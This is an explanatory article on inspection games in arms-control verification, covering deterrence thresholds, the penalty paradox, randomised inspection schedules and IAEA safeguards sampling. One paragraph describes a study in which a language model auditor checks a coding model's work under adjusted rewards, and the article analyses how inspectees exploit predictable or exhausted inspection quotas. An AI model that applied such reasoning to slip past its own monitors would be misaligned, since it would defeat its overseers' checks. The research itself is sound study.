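# The inspection game: arms-control verification and its lessons for AI agreements

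## The basic game between inspector and inspectee

An inspection game is a mathematical model of a conflict between an inspector and an inspectee. The inspector checks whether the inspectee keeps to a rule that the inspectee may gain by secretly breaking. The rule may come from a disarmament treaty, a tax code or a tram company's fare conditions. The inspector lacks the resources to check everything, so it must choose where and when to look, and the inspectee will take that choice into account.

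Inspection games are part of game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what someone else decides. Their study dates to the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned game-theoretic studies of arms-control inspections (Avenhaus 2004, *Applications of Inspection Games*). Theorists later applied the models to auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance (surveyed in Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir 2002, *Inspection games*).

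In an inspection game, the inspector's first aim is to deter violations. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) excludes two similar problems that need different mathematics. One is quality control, where nobody plans the faults to evade inspection. The other is search, such as a destroyer hunting a submarine, where the submarine's crew acts strategically but breaks no rule by hiding.

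### Payoffs and the deterrence threshold

A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for a player. The inspectee gets zero if it complies, a gain G if it commits a violation and escapes detection, and a loss L if the inspector catches it. The detection probability P is the chance that the inspector catches a violation, given its whole inspection plan. If the inspector visits a site with probability 0.5, and a visit exposes a violation four times in five, then P is 0.4.

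Suppose the inspectee gains G from an undetected violation and loses L from a detected one, and the probability of detection is P. A violation then earns (1 − P) × G − P × L on average. Compliance earns zero, so violating is worse than complying when P exceeds G/(G+L), the deterrence threshold. With G = 4 and L = 6, the threshold is 0.4, and a violation earns 1 on average at P = 0.3 but loses 1 at P = 0.5.

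The detection probability needed to deter a violation depends only on the ratio of the gain, G, to the loss, L. If L is nine times G, a probability just above 0.1 is enough. If G is ten times L, the inspector has to catch more than nine violations in ten. Deterring violations that would bring a very large gain therefore requires near-certain detection or a very heavy sanction.

Avenhaus derives the same threshold for a state that has signed a treaty such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. His model omits the cost of inspections. If verification detects violations with a probability above the threshold, it is an equilibrium for the inspector to verify and the state to comply, meaning that neither side gains by changing its strategy alone.

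Avenhaus reports that arms-control officials, administrators and political scientists often criticise analysts for assuming that a state might cheat on an agreement it has ratified. He replies that compliance is a stable equilibrium only if the state would gain nothing by departing from it, and nobody can establish that without working out what a departure would bring. Analysts therefore have to consider cheating in order to prove that a treaty holds, and they can do so without accusing any state.

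The reply is logically sound, but a government may still resent that somebody has to estimate G and L, which means judging what that government would want from a violation and how much it would mind exposure. Part of the analysis does not require such judgments. In the foreword to Avenhaus and Krieger's book, the game theorist Akira Okada points out that the plan that detects a presumed violation soonest depends only on technical quantities such as detection probabilities. The political quantities are needed to determine whether the plan deters violations.

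### Why costly inspection makes both sides unpredictable

Compliance stops being stable once inspections cost something. Suppose each inspection costs the inspector K = 1 and detects any violation with certainty. An undetected violation reduces the inspector's payoff by 10, and a detected one reduces it by 5. The table gives the payoffs for the four possible outcomes, with the inspector's first and the inspectee's second.

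| | Inspectee complies | Inspectee violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | −1, 0 | −6, −6 |
| Inspector does not inspect | 0, 0 | −10, 4 |

No cell of this table is an equilibrium. An inspectee that expects an inspection complies. But an inspector that expects compliance saves 1 by not inspecting, and without an inspection the inspectee earns 4 by violating. An inspector that is certain of a violation inspects, because it would rather lose 6 than 10, and the inspectee then does better by complying again.

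The players can escape the cycle by using mixed strategies, in which each chooses among its actions at random with fixed probabilities. Each player's probabilities must make the other player indifferent between its two actions. If the inspectee strictly preferred to violate, it would always violate, the inspector would always inspect, and the cycle would start again.

The inspectee is indifferent between violating and complying when the inspector inspects with probability 0.4, the deterrence threshold. If the inspectee violates with probability v, the inspector's expected loss is 1 + 5v if it inspects and 10v if it does not. These losses are equal, and the inspector is indifferent, when v = K/(10 − 5) = 0.2. The game has one equilibrium, in which the inspector inspects in 40 per cent of cases and the inspectee violates in 20 per cent.

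It is not obvious that a state would choose at random whether to violate a treaty. With many inspectees, the 0.2 can be read as the share who violate, which is how *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) treats such probabilities. With a single state, it is easier to think of 0.2 as the inspector's degree of suspicion, below which an inspection is not worth its cost. This is also why inspection costs reduce compliance so much. An inspector that fully trusts the inspectee has no reason to inspect, unless it has committed to a plan in advance (inspector leadership).

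### The paradox of penalties

Doubling the penalty from L = 6 to L = 12 lowers the threshold to 4/16, so the inspector needs to inspect with a probability of only 0.25. The probability of a violation stays at 0.2, because it depends only on the inspector's own costs. The harsher penalty therefore reduces inspections without improving compliance, and undetected violations rise from 12 per cent of cases (0.2 × 0.6) to 15 per cent (0.2 × 0.75). The inspector's average loss remains 2, because the savings on inspections are offset by the losses from additional missed violations.

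The political scientist George Tsebelis made this result famous with *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990), which modelled crime as a game between criminals and the police. In this game, the police choose the risk of getting caught, and they can relax when penalties rise. Tsebelis was criticizing the economic theory of crime, which goes back to Gary Becker's 1968 work and treats that risk as fixed, so that a higher penalty must reduce crime.

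The violation probability would halve to 0.1 if an inspection cost 0.5 instead of 1, or if the inspector's loss from an undetected violation were 15 instead of 10. Either change gives the inspector more reason to inspect, so the inspectee has to violate less often to keep the inspector indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting.

Franz Weissing and Elinor Ostrom replied that the paradox holds in some games of this type but not in others (Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Crime and Punishment*). Tsebelis then found the paradox again in two richer models, one in which each side lacks information about the other and one with more than two strategies (Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*). It fails under at least three conditions.

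When inspections often miss violations, a stiffer penalty can be worth having, but only up to the point at which deterrence becomes possible. Suppose an inspection exposes a violation only three times in ten. With a penalty of L = 6, deterrence requires a detection probability of 0.4, which even constant inspection cannot achieve, so the inspectee always violates. At L = 12 the required probability drops to 0.25, which the inspector can achieve, and the probability of violation falls from 1 to about 0.67. Raising the penalty further does not reduce it.

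The paradox also fails when the inspector keeps the penalty. In July 1997 the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported a complaint by Munich's city treasurer that ticket inspectors on public transport brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus modelled the problem as a two-by-two game. An honest passenger pays the fare f, a fare dodger pays the fine b if caught and nothing otherwise, and each check costs the transport association e. In equilibrium the association checks a passenger with probability f/b, and passengers dodge the fare with probability e/b.

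If, to use invented figures, the fare is 3, the fine is 60 and each check costs 1.50, the association checks 5 per cent of passengers, and 2.5 per cent of all passengers travel without a ticket. Doubling the fine halves both rates. The violation rate still equals the cost of an inspection divided by the value of a catch to the inspector, which in Munich is the fine, so a higher fine reduces evasion. In Avenhaus's arms-control treaty model, by contrast, even a detected violation counts as a loss for the inspector, and the sanction on the state adds nothing to the inspector's payoff.

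The model also predicts that fines exactly cover the cost of checks. In Munich they did not, although the association checked passengers about as often as the formula recommends. Avenhaus suspects that the checks were too predictable. Habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before they could start checking, and the association did not adjust the checks enough for how passenger numbers vary by hour and day.

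A third exception arises when players copy each other instead of calculating their strategies. Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated finite populations of citizens and inspectors who tend to copy a peer who has done better. In very large populations, the rates of crime and inspection cycle around the equilibrium without settling there. In smaller ones, chance eventually eliminates one kind of behaviour, and a high penalty makes it more likely that crime disappears. Penalties barely above the gain from crime also work well, while intermediate ones work worst. When inspectors are extremely scarce, the penalty again makes no difference. These findings apply better to speeding drivers than to a handful of governments, which have few peers to copy.

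The same difficulty arises in machine learning. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to write code and another to audit it. Their version of the game has the same kind of mixed equilibrium, which gradual learning may not reach, so they kept adjusting the rewards during training. The share of wrong answers that the coding model submitted fell from 62 to 29 per cent, compared with about 60 per cent under fixed rewards. Each method was tested in a single training run.

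### What people do in the laboratory

In equilibrium, a higher penalty leads to fewer inspections and leaves crime unchanged. The sociologist Heiko Rauhut designed an experiment to test these predictions in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (2009). *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) reports two experiments with 196 participants at the University of Leipzig.

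Participants first earned money in a quiz. The computer then made half of them inspectees and half inspectors for 30 rounds, forming new groups of four each round. The two inspectees in a group could steal from each other. A thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. Each inspectee had one inspector, who could pay 5 points to inspect and received 10 for uncovering a theft. A caught thief kept the 5 points but was fined 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. The first experiment began with the smaller fine and the second with the larger one.

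Here G is 5, so the threshold is 83 per cent when L is 1 and 20 per cent when L is 20. The observed ranges in the table cover the middle half of the averages for each round.

| | Theft, predicted | Theft, observed | Inspection, predicted | Inspection, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light punishment, first experiment | 50% | 54–66% | 83% | 48–56% |
| Light punishment, second experiment | 50% | 64–72% | 83% | 54–64% |
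| Heavy punishment, first experiment | 50% | 33–46% | 20% | 31–40% |
| Heavy punishment, second experiment | 50% | 44–52% | 20% | 42–56% |

Inspectors inspected less when punishment rose, but the drop was much smaller than theory predicts. Theft fell by roughly 20 percentage points in both experiments, although theory predicts no change. Agarwal and colleagues likewise conclude from the laboratory literature that higher punishment reduces inspection and that offenders respond to penalties more than the equilibrium predicts.

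The two deviations are connected. Under the light punishment, inspectors checked about half the time, and a theft earned close to 2 points on average. Under the heavy punishment, they checked around 36 per cent of the time in the first experiment, and a theft lost about 4 points. The heavier penalty deterred theft because inspectors did not cut inspections to the rate at which theft would break even. Rauhut and Junker attribute this to limited rationality. Simulated players who decide without error reproduce the theoretical rates, while those whose decisions are about half random noise come close to the human rates. It is unknown whether governments, which have staff and years to think, would behave more like the error-free players or the noisy ones.

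In a newer experiment, inspection even rose with the size of the sanction, but only when a participant had set the sanction deliberately. Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, put 675 participants into groups of three, in which one member could take 1,500 points meant for a charity. After learning the size of the sanction, an enforcer chose a detection probability between 25 and 85 per cent, with higher probabilities costing more. Enforcers did not choose more detection at higher sanctions when a computer had drawn the sanction at random.

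The potential takers never saw the detection probability, and on average they expected it to be about the same whatever the sanction. They still took less often when sanctions were higher. The threshold helps to explain this. It is 94 per cent with a sanction of 100 points, which is higher than any detection probability the enforcer could choose, and 44 per cent with a sanction of 1,900 points. The experiment does not directly test the paradox, because enforcers earned nothing for catching a taker and so lacked the incentive that produces the equilibrium. But it does suggest that some enforcers take a severe sanction as a sign that the offence matters, and check more as a result.

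Rauhut later tested stronger incentives for inspectors instead of heavier penalties (Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*). Crime fell, as the equilibrium predicts, but inspections also rose, even though in theory the inspection rate depends only on the inspectee's gains and losses. For designers of verification systems, this result is more reassuring than the one on penalties. Heavier penalties deter violations only if inspectors reduce their inspections less than theory predicts, whereas stronger incentives to inspect reduced violations in both theory and the laboratory.

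## Spreading a few inspections over time, and announcing the plan

In early 1963 the Soviet Union would accept three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States and Britain asked for seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit the sites of some unidentified tremors and look for radioactive debris. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) says the standard American figure had once been 20 a year, based on the idea of sampling a fifth of the unidentified events on Soviet territory. It adds that President Kennedy was willing to go down to six or even five if the two sides could agree on how inspections would work.

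The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, regarded more than three visits a year as spying. In July 1963 he withdrew his offer to allow even three, as the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* recounts. The treaty that the three governments signed in August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert.

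*A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962), a memorandum for the research institute RAND, had already treated the problem mathematically. It considered an inspector that may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as weapons from an assembly line or tremors during a test ban.

### Dresher's game

The game has n periods, and the inspector can inspect in m of them. Under a test ban, each unidentified tremor would count as a period. The inspectee intends at most one violation. It knows m and sees each inspection as it happens, so it always knows how many remain. If an inspection and the violation fall in the same period, the inspector detects the violation with certainty and the game ends. A violation in a period without an inspection succeeds.

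Let the gain G and the loss L both equal 1, and let the inspector lose whatever the inspectee wins, and the reverse. The value of the game, which is the inspector's average payoff in equilibrium, is then

−C(n−1, m) / [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)]

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m periods out of n. The probability with which the inspector should inspect in the current period appears in von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*:

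[C(n−1, 0) + … + C(n−1, m−1)] / [C(n, 0) + … + C(n, m)]

After each period, the inspector reapplies the formula with one fewer period and, if it has just inspected, one fewer inspection. Von Stengel writes that Dresher found the values but not these probabilities. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, credit Dresher with both.

With three periods and one inspection, the value is −C(2, 1)/(1 + 3), or −1/2, so the inspectee expects to gain 1/2. The inspector inspects in period 1 with probability 1/4. If it does not inspect then, the formula gives a probability of 1/3 for period 2. If it still has not inspected, it does so in period 3 for certain. Before the game starts, the probabilities that the inspection will fall in periods 1, 2 and 3 are therefore 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

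These probabilities leave the inspectee with nothing to choose between its options:

- If it violates in period 1, it escapes three times in four and earns 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2 on average.
- If it waits for period 2, then a quarter of the time it has already seen the inspection and can violate safely, for a gain of 1. Otherwise it faces a one-in-three risk, and a violation earns 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. The average is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2.
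- If it waits for period 3, then half the time the inspection has gone and it earns 1. The other half of the time it knows that the inspector is coming, so it complies and earns zero. The average is again 1/2.

An inspector that gave each period an equal chance of 1/3 would do worse. The inspectee could wait for the last period, violate only if it had already seen the inspection, and earn 2/3. The extra weight on the last period removes the advantage of waiting. William Foster, the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, faced the same difficulty. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*, he told Soviet diplomats in 1963 that the inspecting side would have to keep one of its three inspections almost until the end of the year, which would leave only two for all the other months.

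In period 1 the risk of detection is 1/4, below the deterrence threshold, which is 1/2 when G and L are equal, so the inspectee expects to gain from a violation. It may still hold off, but only because it expects to gain just as much by waiting.

### Three inspections or seven

We can put rough numbers on the dispute using the negotiators' own estimates. In the State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963), CIA director John McCone noted that Foster expected 40 or 50 unidentified events a year in the Soviet Union, and thought that American intelligence could explain perhaps as many as half of them. That suggests an n between 20 and 50.

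The loss from exposure, L, need not equal the gain, G. For G = 1 and any L, von Stengel's formula for the value of the game multiplies each term C(n, i) in the denominator by L^(m − i). The table shows the inspectee's expected gain from the game as a share of G.

| Unidentified events | Inspections | L equal to G | L nine times G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| 40 | 7 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
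| 20 | 3 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 7 | 0.37 | 0.001 |

If getting caught had harmed the Soviet Union only as much as a secret test would have benefited it, seven inspections would still have left a good deal to be gained by cheating. If getting caught had done nine times as much harm, seven inspections would have removed nearly all of the gain, while three would have left a substantial part of it. So the four inspections in dispute mattered most if the Soviet leadership had much to fear from getting caught, and seismologists could not measure how much it had to fear. Better intelligence also helped a lot. In the case with greater harm, explaining half of the tremors cuts the gain under a quota of three from 0.44 to 0.19, with no additional inspections.

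The figures overstate how well the inspector would do, because the model assumes that every test shows up as an event and that every visit to the right place finds the evidence. Foster told McCone that the proposed system could miss explosions of up to one kiloton in granite, and of 10 to 20 kilotons in tuff, a soft volcanic rock.

Foster's staff also thought that the Soviet Union could get away with a single small test, or perhaps a few, but not with a meaningful series. Von Stengel extends Dresher's game to several violations, such as repeated thefts of nuclear material that add up to enough for a bomb. The inspector's best probabilities of inspecting stay the same however many violations the inspectee still intends, provided that each penalty is in the same proportion to the gain at stake. The inspector therefore does not need to know how many violations it has missed, and if the inspectee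 intends no more, the inspector's plan no longer matters.

### Maschler's two changes

In Dresher's game the inspector gains from catching a violator. The mathematician Michael Maschler instead assumed, as in the basic game, that a detected violation harms both sides, because discovering a secret test would mean that the ban had failed.

The other change, called inspector leadership, lets the inspector announce its mixed strategy in advance, as in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game* (Maschler, 1966). The inspectee has already promised to comply, so it cannot openly threaten to break its word.

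Suppose a detected violation costs the inspector 0.5 and an undetected one costs it 1, with three periods and one inspection as before. The inspector's probabilities do not change, because they depend only on what the inspectee stands to gain and lose. Without a commitment, however, steady compliance is still unstable, as in the basic game, because an inspector that expected it would save its inspection for later. To keep the inspector willing to inspect, the inspectee has to violate with probability 0.4 in period 1. If neither a violation nor an inspection has occurred by period 2, it violates then with probability 2/3.

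A binding plan removes the inspector's temptation to save its inspection. At the equilibrium probabilities, the inspectee is indifferent between violating and complying, so a slightly higher chance of inspection would make compliance strictly better. If the inspector announced 26 per cent for period 1 instead of 25, for example, violating at once would earn the inspectee 0.48 and waiting would earn about 0.51. Because the inspector can always make such an increase while giving up almost nothing, in the solution the inspectee complies at the original probabilities for as long as an inspection remains.

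| | No commitment | Announced plan |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectee complies throughout | 10% | 50% |
| Detected violation | 20% | 0% |
| Undetected violation | 70% | 50% |
| Inspector's expected loss | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Inspectee's expected gain | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Announcing the plan cuts the inspector's expected loss from 0.8 to 0.5 and leaves the inspectee no worse off. An announced plan is therefore easier to negotiate than a larger quota, which would reduce the inspectee's expected gain. The inspector benefits from publishing the odds of an inspection, contrary to the usual intuition that it should keep its intentions to itself, though it still needs to hide the date of the next one.

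*Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) describes a field experiment that varied how often inspectors checked markets for illegal sales of hake, and whether the visits followed a predictable schedule. Vendors hid their fish about 3.5 times as often under frequent, predictable visits as under any other arrangement. They apparently learned when inspectors would come, and frequent visits gave them more chances to do so.

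### When the quota runs out

Announcing the plan does not prevent the violations that remain in the right-hand column. Half the time, the inspector uses its only inspection in period 1 or 2. The inspectee keeps count, so it then knows that no inspections are left and violates undetected. Under an announced plan, the figures in the test-ban table are also the probabilities of this outcome. With 40 events, three inspections and an L of nine times G, the inspectee complies until the quota runs out. In 44 per cent of years, the quota runs out with at least one event still to come.

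A multi-year quota would have reduced the problem. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, raised the idea in an April 1963 letter to Khrushchev, which is in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963). They presented it as a way to make progress on the number of inspections, since inspectors could use such a quota more flexibly than an annual one. The Press' *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* (1963) cited unnamed sources who spoke of about 30 inspections over seven years, although the State Department said nobody had discussed a specific number with Khrushchev.

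In the model, with 40 events a year and the heavier loss, an annual quota of four inspections runs out early in 29 per cent of years. A pool of 30 inspections for the 280 events in a seven-year term runs out early in about 9 per cent of terms. But the comparison allows for only one violation per term, and a pool that ran out well before the end could leave time for a series of tests.

Von Stengel goes further and suggests dropping the fixed number of inspections. The treaty would instead set an overall frequency, and a public randomising device would decide when inspections take place. The risk of inspection would then be the same in the last period as in the first, so the inspectee could never wait for a safe period.

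Such a frequency deters only if it exceeds the deterrence threshold. In the three-period example, an inspection probability just above 1/2 in every period makes the inspectee comply, with slightly more than 1.5 inspections on average. Under a fixed quota of two, the inspectee still has an expected gain of 1/7. If the parties agree on a probability of only 1/3, or one inspection on average, the expected gain from a violation is 1/3 and the inspectee is certain to commit one. The inspector then loses 0.83 on average, compared with 0.5 under an announced plan with a fixed quota of one. A government that cannot get a frequency above the threshold is therefore better off with the quota.

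For the test ban, an L of nine times G would have put the threshold at 0.1. An 11 per cent chance of inspection for each of 40 events a year would have exceeded that threshold and led to an average of 4.4 visits a year, which was between the Soviet offer and the Western demand. But the number would have varied, reaching eight or more in about one year in fifteen. In the January talks, the Soviet delegate Semyon Tsarapkin told Foster that his government would not let inspectors in eight to ten times a year. An annual cap would have met that objection, but it would have brought back the quota, and the inspectee could have counted the visits to see when it was used up.

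### What makes a commitment credible

An inspector that has announced a plan has a reason to depart from it. In the three-period example, suppose the draw selects period 1 and the inspector believes the inspectee is complying. If it inspects, it has no inspection left for the other two periods and can expect to lose 1, compared with only 1/3 if it ignores the draw and saves the inspection. An inspectee that suspects the inspector of reasoning this way has no reason to comply in period 1, and the benefit of the announcement disappears.

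This is why von Stengel has the inspector use a roulette wheel, or some other device whose probabilities the inspectee can verify. Such a device would have suited a test ban quite well. An explosion leaves traces in the ground, so the parties could have waited for an unidentified tremor and then held the draw in front of both delegations. By then the inspectee would already have decided whether to test. The treaty would have had to oblige the inspector to inspect whenever the draw selected an event, even if it saw no reason to.

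Under the American proposal of January 1963, an international official would instead certify which events were eligible, and the United States and Britain would then choose among those on Soviet territory. This discretion was valuable because a government that could explain half of the tremors from secret intelligence would not want to waste visits on them. A public draw gives up that advantage unless the inspecting side strikes events off the list beforehand, which would reveal how much its intelligence services can see. Random selection therefore looks most attractive where the inspector has little private information about which events are suspicious.

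Routine notice can also commit an inspector to a plan. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, base inspector leadership on the assumption that the inspector tells the inspectee its safeguards procedures in advance. They apply this leadership model to inspections that can produce false alarms.

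## Nuclear safeguards and imperfect inspections

Safeguards are the measures the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards on all the material in their peaceful nuclear activities. The IAEA carried out its first inspection in 1962. In 2024, by its own count, it carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

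### What inspectors check

Each state reports how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors compare these reports with the operators' records, count items such as fuel assemblies, measure a sample of them, and check the seals and cameras they left on earlier visits. Where a plant handles material as powder, liquid or gas, they also calculate how much should still be there from what went in and what came out. They look for unreported material and activities too, for example by analysing dust for traces of uranium and plutonium.

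The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. It also estimates how long a well-prepared state would need to turn each material into metal weapon components.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from pure compounds, 1–3 months from spent fuel |
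| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | As for plutonium |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 3–12 months |

Inspectors have to detect a diversion before the state can turn the material into a weapon, so they need to check material more often if it can be converted faster. The IAEA (2026) aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within one month.

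When inspectors choose how many items to measure, they commonly aim for a detection probability of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.9. The IAEA does not derive these levels from what a state would gain by cheating or lose by being caught, and it calls deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable".

Inspectors usually give 24 hours' notice at facilities with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week's notice elsewhere. They may also make some routine visits unannounced. At fuel fabrication plants, operators file their production data to an electronic mailbox almost in real time, and inspectors arrive at short notice on random dates, so operators have to commit to their figures before they know whether anyone will check them.

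### How many items to measure

Suppose a store holds N containers, a state has emptied r of them, and inspectors measure n chosen at random. The chance that inspectors don't measure a given emptied container is 1 − n/N, so the chance that they miss all r is about (1 − n/N)^r. The IAEA solves this formula for n to find the sample size it needs. If it is willing to accept a probability β of missing the diversion, then n = N × (1 − β^(1/r)), rounded up.

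If a state has 1,000 containers, each holding 0.8 kg of plutonium, it has to empty ten to obtain 8 kg. Inspectors must measure 259 containers, or about 26 per cent, to have a 95 per cent probability of detecting this. The table shows how this number changes, and how large the loss L must be relative to the gain G for each detection probability to exceed the deterrence threshold.

| Detection probability | Sample if 1 is emptied | Sample if 10 are emptied | Sample if 100 are emptied | Deters if L exceeds |
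|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 200 | 23 | 3 | 4 × G |
| 0.5 | 500 | 67 | 7 | G |
| 0.9 | 900 | 206 | 23 | G/9 |
| 0.95 | 950 | 259 | 30 | G/19 |

The IAEA's lowest detection probability is enough to deter a state that would lose more than four times as much if caught as it would gain if it succeeded. The highest deters a state even if the gain is several times the loss, but it requires nine times as many measurements when ten containers are missing. These probabilities apply to one inspection of one store, and a state that wants a bomb may have to get past several inspections.

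The formula assumes that a measurement always exposes an emptied container. A careful diverter would instead take 8 grams from each of the 1,000 containers, which also adds up to 8 kg. Every container in the sample would then be missing 1 per cent of its contents, too little for a quick radiation check to reveal. Inspectors therefore divide the sample between fast, crude methods and slow, precise ones.

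### When measurement errors hide a diversion

Bulk material raises the same difficulty for a whole plant. Suppose a plant starts the year with 50 kg of plutonium, receives 400 kg and ships 390 kg. It should have 60 kg left, but inspectors measure 53 kg. The 7 kg difference is called "material unaccounted for". Somebody may have taken the plutonium, or the difference may come from errors in weighing and sampling.

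If these errors have a standard deviation of 4 kg, or 1 per cent of what the plant received, then a difference of 7 kg is not very unusual for an honest operator. The inspector has to decide how large a difference should trigger an alarm. A lower limit catches more diversions but produces more false alarms. The table assumes normally distributed errors and a diversion of 8 kg. The last column is for a plant whose errors are twice as large.

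| False-alarm rate | Alarm limit | Chance of detection | Chance with twice the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 12.4 kg | 14% | 2% |
| 1% | 9.3 kg | 37% | 9% |
| 5% | 6.6 kg | 64% | 26% |
| 10% | 5.1 kg | 76% | 39% |

The 7 kg in the example would trigger an alarm if the false-alarm rate were set at 5 per cent, but not at 1 per cent. The IAEA generally keeps the rate very low and gives 1 per cent as an example. If inspectors ran one such test a year at each of 1,300 locations, there would be about 13 false alarms a year to investigate at a rate of 1 per cent and about 65 at 5 per cent.

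The error grows with the amount of material, while a significant quantity stays at 8 kg. Accounting alone therefore works worst at the largest plants, which is one reason inspectors also rely on seals and cameras.

### False alarms in the game

In the basic game, a compliant inspectee earns zero. With measurement errors, it faces a false alarm with probability α, which costs it F in lost production, extra inspections and suspicion, so compliance now earns −αF. A violation still earns G − P(G + L) on average. Compliance pays if

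P(G + L) > G + αF

With G = 4, L = 6, F = 1 and α = 0.05, the detection probability has to exceed 4.05/10, or 0.405, compared with 0.400 without false alarms. False alarms barely change this threshold, but the false-alarm rate strongly affects the test's chance of detecting a diversion. At the smaller plant, a rate of 1 per cent gives a detection probability of 0.37, which is too low to deter this inspectee, while 5 per cent gives 0.64, well above the threshold. The lowest rate that deters is about 1.2 per cent.

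Without a commitment, compliance is unstable here too, because an inspector that trusted the state would treat every alarm as false and raise the limit until alarms stopped. If the inspector loses 1 from a false alarm and, as before, 10 from an undetected violation and 5 from a detected one, then in equilibrium the state violates with a probability of just under 2 per cent and the inspector's expected loss is about 0.14.

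Avenhaus showed that an inspector can do better by announcing a suitable false-alarm rate and keeping to it. If the announced rate is just above 1.2 per cent, the state strictly prefers to comply, and the inspector's expected loss falls to about 0.01, which comes from the remaining false alarms. This is inspector leadership applied to a statistical test, and it requires the inspector to keep investigating alarms that it believes are false.

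A suitable false-alarm rate does not always exist. At the plant with twice the error, deterrence requires a rate of about 11 per cent if F is 1. If an alarm amounts to a public accusation of bomb-making and F is 20, no rate works, because raising α harms compliant states before it makes the test good enough to deter. Inspectors can reduce F by responding to an alarm with a quiet second measurement before anyone accuses the state.

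### When to return, and which state to visit

A state may also gain more from a violation the longer it goes undetected. Suppose inspectors make a thorough inspection at the end of each year and can add one interim inspection. If the interim inspection always takes place at the end of June, a state that starts a diversion in January or July has six months before the next inspection.

In *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections*, Diamond (1982) showed how best to randomise the date of the interim inspection. The date is drawn from roughly the first 63 per cent of the year, with later dates in that period more likely. The final months are left out because the year-end inspection covers them. Whenever the state starts a violation, it then has at most 4.4 months on average before the next inspection.

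The result depends on the state having to fix its starting date in advance. A state that can wait for the interim inspection and start the next day is safe from detection until the end of the year. If the inspection comes after t months, starting in January gives the state t undetected months and waiting gives it 12 − t. These add up to 12, so one of the two plans yields at least six months on average, whatever the inspector does. Since operators notice inspectors in their plants, random dates help most if another surprise visit is always possible.

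Inspectors also have to divide their effort between states. *Efficient Distributions of Arms-Control Inspection Effort* (Avenhaus and Kilgour, 2004) finds that the best division depends on how detection improves with effort. Suppose inspectors have ten days to divide between two identical states. If the sites are complicated and the first days are spent learning the layout, five days in a state might give a detection probability of 0.2 and ten days 0.8. Splitting the time equally gives 0.2 in each state. Spending all ten days in one state, chosen at random, gives 0.4 in each, provided neither state knows which will be inspected.

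That is the convex case, in which each extra day adds more than the last. If five days give a detection probability of 0.6 and ten days give 0.8, the detection function is concave, and splitting the time is better (0.6, against 0.4 for concentrating it). Item sampling is concave too. In the store with ten emptied containers, the first 130 measurements bring the detection probability to 75 per cent, and the next 129 add only 20 percentage points. Inspectors who count and measure declared items should therefore spread their effort, while those searching a large site may do better to concentrate it.

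### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

All these calculations are about places inspectors can visit. In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material and found it in order. Meanwhile Iraq was building a secret programme to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha, the nuclear centre the inspectors visited. The IAEA discovered the size of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers.

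Better sampling would not have prevented this detection failure. A state can choose how to acquire its material, so deterrence depends on the chance of detection on the path inspectors watch least. In Iraq, inspectors were likely to notice missing reactor fuel but had almost no chance of finding an undeclared plant.

The IAEA responded by trying to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct. In 1997 it adopted a model for an additional agreement that gives inspectors access to more places. Inspectors normally have to give 24 hours' notice, but in some cases two hours is enough if they are already on a site. The IAEA now also analyses each state's possible paths to a weapon and plans inspections around them.

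In North Korea the IAEA did detect a problem. In 1992 the government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Samples from its reprocessing plant indicated that it had separated plutonium several times, and so probably had more than it declared. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two sites suspected of holding nuclear waste. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Security Council urged it to comply but imposed no sanctions. A 1994 deal with the United States froze plutonium production for eight years. After the deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and it tested a bomb in 2006.

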